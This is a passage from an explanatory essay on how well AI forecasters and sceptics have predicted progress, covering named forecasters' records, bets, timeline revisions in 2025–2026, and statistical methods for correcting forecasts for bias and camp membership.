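In the later tournament, forecasters underestimated benchmarks and slightly overestimated economic indicators, while the 2025 respondents came close on most benchmarks and badly underestimated revenue. The two economic measures are different, since a technology company's market value depends on much more than AI. Even so, a fixed tendency to overestimate AI would not produce both patterns.

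### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey in January 2026, again covering benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. The AI Futures Project had posted no interim results on its blog by early October, so the only early signs come from related forecasts.

One of the survey's questions asks for the year's highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In January the record was 154, and Cotra predicted 169 by year's end. By April, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a 73% chance of a score of at least 170.

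Cotra had also predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Within weeks she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026). She had also predicted that AI would probably not produce a paper fit for a top mathematics journal that year, and she revisited this forecast in August in *hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had decided it was wrong, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. Like the expert panel's first results, these early signs probably exaggerate how far forecasters have underestimated AI.

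## Named forecasters on opposing sides

Most people who answer forecasting surveys are anonymous, but a few dozen well-known people do much of the public arguing about AI. Their forecasts are easy to look up and to quote selectively. A fair comparison includes only claims with a date and a checkable result, and covers both sides' misses equally thoroughly.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

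"AI 2027" is unusually easy to check because it contains many numerical predictions. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 by comparing the actual pace of change on each measure with the pace in the scenario. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached the predicted $500 billion about four months late, while its annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. The authors also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but they now put the lead at two months at most.

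The authors averaged over categories to get the 65% figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less central. This made their record look worse, since the median of the individual predictions is 84%. They were more generous to themselves about the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which a strict grader would use, but they blame an error in the graph and also report a figure of 1.04 for the model behind it.

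Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts overall progress by autumn 2026 at 70–90% of the pace in the "AI 2027" scenario. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. This is a good record for what Todd calls an especially aggressive scenario, but the claims that made it famous, about superhuman AI and what it does to people, concern 2027 and later.

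Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on every benchmark in the AI Digest survey except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast missed by more and was too low, at $17 billion compared with an actual $30 billion. She explains in Planned Obsolescence that part of this error came from the survey's outdated starting figure. The same growth from a better figure would have given about $24 billion.

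For 2026, Cotra listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with a 20% chance. She scored them in mid-August, in *hurtling through 2026*. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game without special help and earning perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably done only one, producing a publishable mathematics paper. Another was organising a wedding, which nobody had seen an AI do.

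Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may still prove accurate, since they imply that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones will be completed by the end of December. In January, people whose views she respects had told her that her forecasts were probably too bullish.

The heads of AI companies have made bolder claims. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* rates Amodei's claim false in any relevant sense and Musk's mostly false. Musk now predicts that AI will be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Todd is kinder to company leaders as a group. He thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six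 to 18 months would have done well.

### Sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, publishes a list of predictions each year. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) was highly confident that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year. He also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of ten tasks on which he had a bet. A year later, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. Taylor checked the ten-task prediction and agreed with him.

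This is a better score than any enthusiast's, but many of the predictions were easier, because predictions that something dramatic won't happen within a year usually come true. If each of 17 events had a 6% chance, someone who said "no" every time would be right about 16 times on average. Marcus's opponents would also have made some of the same predictions. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, treated 2027 as the most likely year for artificial general intelligence and had somewhat later median dates, so they did not expect it in 2025 either.

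Vague wording also helps forecasters claim success. Marcus gave himself seven out of seven for his 2024 predictions, and forum commenters argued over whether he deserved it. He had predicted no massive advance that year. Some commenters thought OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, were such an advance, while others agreed with him because GPT-5 had not been released.

Marcus's clearest miss was a comment on somebody else's forecast, so it would not count against his yearly score. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. According to Todd, Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Schmidt was at most a few months early, since Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

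Forecasters who were not sceptics also made this mistake. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might well arrive by 2030, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. The median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054.

Bryan Caplan, the economist who criticised Tetlock's choice of questions, lost a bet he made in January 2023 that no AI would earn A grades on five of six of his economics exams before 2029. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of the exams when he made the bet, and GPT-4 earned an A on it about two months later.

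The roboticist Rodney Brooks has perhaps the best method among the sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and human space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) was the seventh review, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) continued the series. Because he fixed the list years ahead, he cannot switch to easier questions as he learns more, but he chose the original questions and grades the answers himself.

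Some sceptical forecasts cover too long a period to check yet. In the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that AI will transform the economy and society "on the timescale of decades". A sudden economic boom would be strong evidence against them. Todd finds no large effects on output or employment so far, but he says that he and most other forecasters expected none by now, so their absence hardly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Their main claim is therefore as untested as the second half of "AI 2027".

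### How the choice of claims shapes a record

Enthusiasts tend to look bad in collections of famous predictions. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public claims about AI. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only the claim that AI would win gold at the mathematical Olympiad came true. Among the 12 claims about 2025 that Taylor evaluated, one was right, one was partly right and ten were wrong. Nine of those ten overestimated AI, and the other, Taylor's own, underestimated it.

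Taylor warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely than others to expect impressive AI. Someone who expects nothing unusual next year has little to announce. Respondents to the 421-person survey all answered the same questions, whether or not they had anything striking to say, and most of their benchmark forecasts were close or too low. Todd looked at forecasts from panels and likewise found that nearly everyone underestimated AI. Collecting bold claims and surveying a group can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same period.

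Fame also affects which forecasters people notice. Tetlock's better-known experts were slightly less accurate than the others, perhaps partly because striking views attract an audience. Famous sceptics who become convinced by AI also lose the label, so observers who look only at the remaining sceptics will see a group that never changes its mind, even if many former members did.

For the same reason, these records can't show whether belonging to a camp causes errors. Even a flawless comparison of Marcus's and Cotra's scores would cover only two people, who differ in profession, friends, income and knowledge as well as in their expectations. Each also chose which claims to make.

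### What bets add

A bet solves part of this problem, because two people will bet only on a claim they disagree about. They also have to agree on the wording in advance, and neither can quietly drop the claim later.

The best-known example is a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* A panel of judges will decide whether AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if they can, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if they can't.

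If Brundage's chance of winning is p, the bet is fair to him when

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p),

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. In January 2025 the users of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17%. Marcus and Brundage say that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence. He may also have valued a public test of his views more than the money, so it would be unwise to read 91% as his exact belief.

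Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks by September 2026. That count seems strict, since Taylor thought that AI could perhaps already pass the reading comprehension task in 2025. Another task is to convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Cotra reports that by August 2026, AI agents had found formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. But finding a new proof is different from converting any published one, and some of the other tasks require work that only exceptional people can do. Brundage still needs the judges to count eight tasks as solved.

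Some forecasters have also bet on both sides, which makes it hard to say which camp they belong to. In Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet against rapid progress. They would win if at most one of a list of milestones, such as a robot that can unload a dishwasher, was met by the end of 2025. But Barnett was also Caplan's opponent in the exam bet, and in 2025 Besiroglu bet that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal.

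A refusal to bet is harder to interpret. Marcus twice offered Musk $1 million bets on his predictions and received no answer. A commenter on Cotra's forecasts offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. People may decline a bet because they doubt their own forecasts, dislike gambling, distrust the judge or have better uses for their money.

### Why catastrophe is hard to bet on

Someone who bets on an AI catastrophe that kills everyone can't collect if they're right. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first, so the worried person can spend the money now and pay back a larger sum later if the catastrophe hasn't happened.

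Suppose that Mara thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction within ten years and Leo thinks there is none. Leo gives Mara $1,000 today. He could otherwise invest it at 5% a year, which would grow to

1,000 × 1.05¹⁰ = $1,629,

so he wants at least that much back. Mara expects to repay only if humanity survives, which she gives an 80% chance. She should therefore agree to repay up to 1,629 / 0.8 = $2,036.

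Any repayment between these two sums suits both of them, but the highest amounts to a loan at 7.4% a year, a rate at which many people borrow without expecting the world to end. Leo may also demand extra interest in case Mara can't or won't repay, which could close the gap between the two sums. A bet like this is therefore a poor measure of fear, even when the two people disagree greatly.

Forecasters can bet on smaller disasters instead, but they have to define them carefully. In 2025 Brundage said that AI seemed likely to become capable that year of causing a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taylor judges this probably false because there is no strong sign of it. But the claim was about what AI could cause, so a year without such an incident doesn't settle it.

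### Changes of mind in 2025 and 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027" with others, have moved their dates both earlier and later. The table lists their forecasts. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher comes later, when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

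| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Automated coder | Lifland: May 2031 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Both: likely in 2027 |

These forecasters had some reason to lengthen their timelines during 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that AI might by then succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours, but AI fell well short. The length of task that AI could manage was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 days but without the leap that the boldest forecasts required.

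The revisions in 2026 went the other way. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made both men's dates more than a year earlier. The sharpest change came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cited a METR report as the biggest single reason. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, roughly 2 to the power of 0.8.

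Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given an acceleration that large less than a 4% chance. Suppose that a forecaster is 80% confident in this model, and that a rival model gives the same result a 40% chance. By Bayes' theorem, confidence in the original model should fall to

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.29.

A drastic revision was therefore reasonable if METR's central estimate is right. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. At the low end, the same arithmetic gives an acceleration of only 1.2 due to AI, a much weaker reason to change the forecast. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why their model was wrong.

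Other forecasters changed their forecasts at about the same time. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Some experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

### Evidence or the camp

The "AI 2027" forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025, which is the best sign that they were following evidence. The change was awkward for people known for a scenario with 2027 in its name, and loyalty to their camp would have given them a reason not to make it.

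The revisions of November 2026 are harder to interpret because so many people changed their forecasts at once. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, complains that many of the revisions corrected an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going, so he asks why anyone needed three people from METR to confirm it. One possible reason is that the companies profit from such claims and METR does not. Another, which would lead to the same revision, is that this community trusts METR, as the worried debaters of 2023 trusted alignment researchers.

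Members of the camp did not all change their views in the same way, however. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and fears that some people are overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings at first but became less comfortable with them. He thinks extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

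Tadepalli also explains why a sceptic might accept METR's findings and hardly change their forecast. METR measured the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines doubt a later step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that beats experts in every field, because progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about that step.

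Well-known sceptics have changed their views less. Marcus predicted in his list for 2026 that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and in September he still seriously doubted Musk's date of 2027. The same month, Naam (2026) argued against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* General distrust of new technology probably does not explain his view, since he foresaw the booms in solar power and batteries long before most people did.

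Sceptics can change their forecasts less without being more stubborn. Suppose some new evidence is five times as likely if superhuman AI is close as it is if AI will take decades. Someone who had given the early date a 20% chance should now give it 56%, a rise of 36 points. Someone who had given it 1% should now give it 5%, a rise of 4 points. Both changes are correct, but only the first is large enough to attract attention. A sceptic who says only that something won't happen by 2027 can go from 1% to 5% and still make the same statement. To find out whether the two sides respond equally, someone would have to collect probabilities from both on the same dated question, before and after the same report.

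## Ways to correct a forecast for temperament and camp

Readers often can't tell whether a forecaster is following the evidence or a camp, but they may still be able to correct the forecast. The most direct method is to measure how far someone's past forecasts leaned in one direction, then remove that lean from the new ones.

### Measuring a lean and removing it

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, corrects its own experts' forecasts this way. It asks academics for the probability of events such as an election dispute that leads to more than ten deaths. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little compared their answers with the outcomes for 69 events that would clearly be bad for democracy. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% happened.

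The quarter of experts who rated American democracy lowest overestimated the danger most, and their forecasts scored only slightly better than always answering 50%. Their gloomy outlook predicted both the direction and the size of their errors. But most of the events did not happen, so anyone who gave low probabilities would have scored well. The surveys also included only nine neutral events, too few to show whether the experts overestimate the chance of bad events in particular or, like Tetlock's hedgehogs, of any kind of change.

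Such a lean is hard to detect without outcomes to check against. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) looked for expert bias in 19 waves of the same group's surveys and did not find it. They studied ratings of how democratic the country is, which no later outcome can prove right or wrong.

Little corrected the forecasts by fitting a curve that shows how often events happened at each level of the experts' median forecast. The curve changes a new median of 50% to 14%, and 70% to 41%. The table gives the average squared error before and after the correction.

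| Forecast | Individual experts | Median of all experts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Corrected | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Little appears to have fitted and tested the curve on the same 69 events, so it will probably do less well on new ones.

A simpler correction shifts every forecast by the same amount on the log-odds scale, where

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose that when a group gives events a 20% chance, they happen 40% of the time. The log-odds are −1.39 for 20% and −0.41 for 40%, so the correction is to add about 0.98 to the group's log-odds. If the group gives a new event a 10% chance, the correction raises the log-odds from −2.20 to −1.22, a probability of about 23%. Unlike adding or subtracting percentage points, this method always gives a probability between 0% and 100%.

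The shift is unreliable if the record is short. With ten independent questions, the corrected forecast could be anywhere from 8% to 51% within the 95% margin of error. With 50, the range would still be 14% to 34%. Questions about AI are rarely independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, 50 questions would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

The past questions also have to resemble the new one. In 2025 Ajeya Cotra was too bullish on most benchmarks and much too bearish on revenue, so a correction based on her benchmark forecasts would have made her revenue forecast worse. A forecaster's lean can also change over time. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (September 2025) gave a corrected probability of 41% that senior Justice Department officials would override normal procedures to pursue a critic of the president.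 On Little's curve, that corresponds to about 70% before the correction. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that this has since happened. One such case doesn't discredit the method, but it shows the danger of assuming that experts who used to raise false alarms still do.

This method is unreliable for estimates of extinction. Human extinction has never happened, so the correction has to be based on forecasts of much more common events, and the result depends on an arbitrary choice of formula. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%. Suppose their 20% forecasts came true 40% of the time. One could correct for this by adding 20 percentage points to every forecast, doubling it, or adding 0.98 to its log-odds. All three rules fit that record perfectly, but they turn 3% into 23%, 6% and 8% respectively.

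Little's curve gives no reason to trust any fixed rule, because it lowers the log-odds by 1.8 at a forecast of 50% but by only 0.8 at 80%. Bright Line Watch suspects that its experts are also too pessimistic about what would follow if certain events happened, but it rightly leaves those forecasts uncorrected because it has no past record for them.

### Averaging across camps

If one camp tends to forecast too high and another too low, averaging their forecasts can cancel the biases without anyone having to measure them. Suppose enthusiasts predict that AI will score 90% on a test, sceptics predict 50%, and the result is 70%. Each camp is off by 20 points, but the average of their forecasts is 70%.

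Now suppose that the enthusiasts predict 60%, the sceptics predict 40%, and the result is 80%. The average misses by 30 points, which is better than the sceptics' 40 but worse than the enthusiasts' 20. If the two camps' errors are a and b, then

squared error of the average = average squared error − ((a − b) / 2)².

This is 400 − 400 = 0 in the first case and 1,000 − 100 = 900 in the second. Averaging removes only the part of the error on which the camps differ.

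Different groups' forecasts of AI have often been wrong in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. The experts came closer, so averaging the two groups' forecasts would have been less accurate than using the experts' forecasts alone. A shared error also explains why taking the median improved Bright Line Watch's forecasts less than removing the pessimism did.

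The average also depends on who takes part. If 30 enthusiasts say 90% and 10 sceptics say 50%, the average of all 40 people is 80%. Averaging each camp separately and then averaging the two results gives 70%. This stops a large camp from outvoting a small one, but it also lets a few people with unusual views get half the weight by calling themselves a camp.

The kind of average matters a great deal for small probabilities. After the eight-week debate, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The ordinary average of these is about 10%, but averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%. The choice of average changes the answer far more than the debate changed either group's median.

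Just reading other people's forecasts may not help. *Predicting progress* reports a three-year tournament in which 520 people forecast trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide levels. Seeing diverse forecasts did not make them more accurate. Chen (2023), in *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare*, describes the experiment's first year. The researchers adapted forecasts and reasons from experts' answers and presented them to each participant as coming from five teammates. Some participants saw five similar views and others saw five varied ones, and the two groups were equally accurate.

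Participants who saw similar views revised their forecasts more often. They may have taken the agreement as evidence, as members of a camp might when everyone around them agrees.

### Training and better habits

Training aims to improve each person's judgement directly. In the Good Judgment Project, Mellers et al. (2014) tested training, teamwork and tracking the best performers by randomly assigning forecasters to different conditions. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen et al., 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6–11% over four years of tournaments. An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.20 to between about 0.18 and 0.19.

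That is a good result for an hour's work, but the training probably does little to correct errors that come from camp identity, because Satopää and colleagues found that it mainly reduced noise. A pessimist who takes the course may forecast more consistently but remain just as pessimistic.

Starting from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases, can help. For example, if 3 of 20 comparable bills became law, a forecaster would start at 15% and then adjust for whatever is unusual about the new bill. Temperament has less influence on a count than on a general impression. In *Predicting progress*, accurate forecasters' explanations focused on base rates and uncertainty, while inaccurate forecasters fell back on general pessimism. This is only a correlation, and people who look up base rates may be more careful in other ways.

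Base rates are misleading when the world has changed. In September 2025 an AI forecasting system from the company Mantic gave an 18% chance that the US government would try to revoke a naturalised American's citizenship for something the person did after naturalisation. Its explanations relied heavily on historical precedent. Bright Line Watch's experts gave 53% after the correction for pessimism, and the government did try.

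People also disagree about which past cases are similar, as the two sides did in the eight-week debate, and a person's camp may well influence which ones come to mind.

Another habit is to consider the opposite, by imagining that one's forecast turned out wrong and listing the likely reasons. This should help people who know the contrary evidence but have neglected it. It may do little for people who have already thought about the opposing case, since the debaters could summarise each other's arguments accurately and still barely changed their estimates. It is also easy to list only weak objections, which may make a forecaster more confident than before. Asking someone from the other camp whether the list is fair can guard against this.

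### Tournaments and political attitudes

Nobody has to follow these habits in ordinary public argument. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, so someone who says it can claim to have been right whatever happens. In a tournament, rival camps must give numbers for the same events and are scored by the same rule. Organisers can also pay for accuracy, which reduces partisan cheerleading in surveys.

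The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes studied whether forecasting also moderates people's politics. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), proposes that participants have to think critically about their own beliefs, and so become more moderate and see their opponents as more moderate. According to Good Judgment's summary of their two-year tournament on US domestic events, the forecasters' policy preferences were less polarised than those of people who did not forecast. The forecasters also described their own politics as more moderate and attributed more moderate views to the other side.

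Harford (2018), in *Why good forecasters become better people*, reads the research as suggesting that regular forecasting may improve a person's character. That conclusion is sound only if the two groups in the research were alike at the start and equally likely to stay until the end. People who keep forecasting for two years may have been unusually tolerant of uncertainty and of their opponents before they began.

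Moderating forecasts is a good policy for two camps that can't tell which of them is right, but not for a camp that has better evidence. Suppose that one camp gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 10%, and they move to 60% and 40%. If the event happens, the average squared error across the two camps falls from 0.41 to 0.26, and it falls by the same amount if the event doesn't happen. But the squared error of the camp that was right rises from 0.01 to 0.16.

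Another weakness of tournaments on AI risk is that alarmed and sceptical forecasters may give short-range answers too similar for the scores to change either side's mind about 2100.

### Scoring predictions of other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring is meant to give forecasters feedback on questions that won't resolve for decades. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with excellent forecasting records and splitting them into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and judge well, the best strategy is to work hard and report an honest estimate.

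Karger and colleagues tested the idea on questions whose answers arrived within weeks. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first could win $100 for accuracy, the second could win $100 for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third had a random prize draw. The table gives each group's median score for its central estimates and for its full range of estimates. Lower scores are better.

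| Group | Central estimates | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| Random prize draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For central estimates, rewarding people for matching superforecasters worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy. For the full range, it worked slightly less well. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) says that because the participants were not predicting one another, the test is much closer to a different method, which uses a trusted set of forecasts in place of the truth. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters did predict each other's answers about how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy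 that the government didn't adopt.

The obvious danger is conformity. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about being right and about winning the prize. Her best answer is

(α × her own estimate + π × the answer she expects from others) / (α + π),

where α is the weight she puts on the truth and π is the weight she puts on the prize. Suppose that she thinks a risk is 20% but expects the other team to say 2%. If she values truth and prize equally, she should answer 11%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her, she should answer 3.8%.

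The model assumes that everyone has unbiased evidence, so a forecaster expects others to agree with her on average and has no reason to report anything other than what she believes. Karger and colleagues argue that this assumption is realistic for a team of forecasters with strong track records. It plainly doesn't hold for AI risk, where each camp knows that the other's estimates are very different.

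Private information causes a similar problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some obscure fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%, so a forecaster can safely use it. But if the fact concerns an unreleased AI model and each person has a 0.1% chance of learning it, the chance that they all miss it is 95%, so a forecaster who knows about the model will earn more by ignoring it.

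The 2022 tournament avoided some of this by asking for people's own estimates separately from their predictions of others' estimates. Organisers can still reward conformity if they give more weight to the people who predict others best. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the fifth of experts who predicted others best put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, while the worst fifth put it at 32%. The figures for superforecasters were 0.4% and 7%. The paper suggests that the best predictors probably understood their opponents' arguments best. But low estimates can also produce good prediction scores, so weighting people by their scores would lower the group's estimate whether or not the risk is low.

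In a 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues recommend treating these scores as an imperfect substitute for accuracy and trusting them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict events that later resolve. They also suggest pairing each long-range question with one about other people's answers, so that forecasters get some feedback within days.

### AI systems as outside forecasters

AI forecasting systems might seem neutral between camps because they have no friends to please or careers to protect. Most are ordinary language models with added software that guides them through research. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander used FutureSearch's system to estimate the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes for $8, citing 212 sources. A rival system, Preseen, gave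 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

By July 2026 the best AI systems had roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute takes the benchmark's questions partly from data series, such as economic statistics and share prices, and partly from prediction markets. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

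Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question. Of 527 forecasters, human and AI, none reliably beat that price. A system could therefore score well mostly by copying the market price, and would then share any lean the market has.

AI systems can also acquire a lean from their training data or their makers, as Alexander mentions. The makers' influence is especially awkward on AI questions, because the companies that build the underlying models profit from expectations about AI. Different systems' forecasts can also differ widely. Bright Line Watch's July 2026 report compares three systems on the chance that at least two American judges or legislators will be victims of murder or attempted murder in 2027–2028. Preseen gave 27%, Mantic 50% and FutureSearch 87%.

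There is better evidence for using AI forecasters to do research. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7% chance that a senior US military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post by the end of 2026. Preseen and FutureSearch gave 100% and 99%, because they had found a former vice admiral who was already running for Congress. Knowing that fact would have corrected the human forecast better than any adjustment for temperament.

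It is much less clear whether AI systems forecast AI well. The institute's July results include no separate score for questions about AI. A fair test would use new questions, because a model may have learned the answers to old ones in training. Researchers could also ask models from rival companies about each company's prospects, to see whether each model's forecasts are biased towards its own maker.

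People can still dismiss a forecast they dislike when an AI makes it. Alexander asked the two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, which his own movement is spending money and effort to achieve. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably too different from the ones these systems are good at, and noted that AI experts had outperformed superforecasters on AI before. Both points are reasonable, but he also admitted that he rejects the systems "the first time they really challenge my worldview."

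### A procedure for readers

A reader who wants to form their own view of AI can use parts of all these methods without a tournament or a long record:

1. **Separate speed from outcome.** Write down how likely rapid AI progress is, then how likely the harm is with and without it.
2. **Write the forecast before looking at what one's own camp thinks.** After looking, record any change and whether a new fact or only the camp's number prompted it.
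3. **State the opposing case** in terms that someone who holds it would accept.
4. **Name a crux**, with a date, and say what the forecast would become either way.

Suppose a reader gives rapid progress a 50% chance, and puts the risk of some serious harm at 20% if progress is rapid and 4% if it isn't. The reader's overall forecast is 12%. They then learn that their camp's forecast is 40%, based on an 80% chance of rapid progress and a risk of 45% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Adopting only the camp's view of speed would raise the reader's forecast to about 17%. Most of the disagreement is about what AI would do, so reading more about the pace of progress won't settle it.

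For the crux, the reader might choose a specific finding by safety testers and give it a 25% chance of appearing by the end of 2027. If that finding would raise the forecast from 12% to 24%, its absence by then should lower the forecast to 8%, because 0.25 × 24% + 0.75 × 8% = 12%. A reader who would stay at 12% without the finding has one of the numbers wrong.

These steps don't require guessing at anyone's personality. If a worried researcher argues that a published test shows dangerous behaviour, a reader can check whether the test supports the claim. The researcher's anxiety doesn't change the data or the logic. Temperament is still a reasonable guide to what evidence may be missing, since an anxious person may have searched harder for bad news and a cheerful person for good news.

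Adjusting for a forecaster's temperament after checking her argument can correct the same error twice. Suppose a gloomy forecaster gives a bad outcome a 30% chance, and a reader finds that she counted one piece of evidence twice and should have said 20%. Her past forecasts also suggest a correction for gloom that would lower 30% to 20%. If her gloom usually affects her forecasts through double counting, fixing the mistake has already removed the lean. Applying the same log-odds shift again would give about 13%, which is too low.

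When a reader can't check an argument because it depends on private information or on judgement the forecaster can't fully explain, it makes sense to consider the source. But the forecaster's measured lean on similar questions is a much better basis for a correction than an impression of their character.
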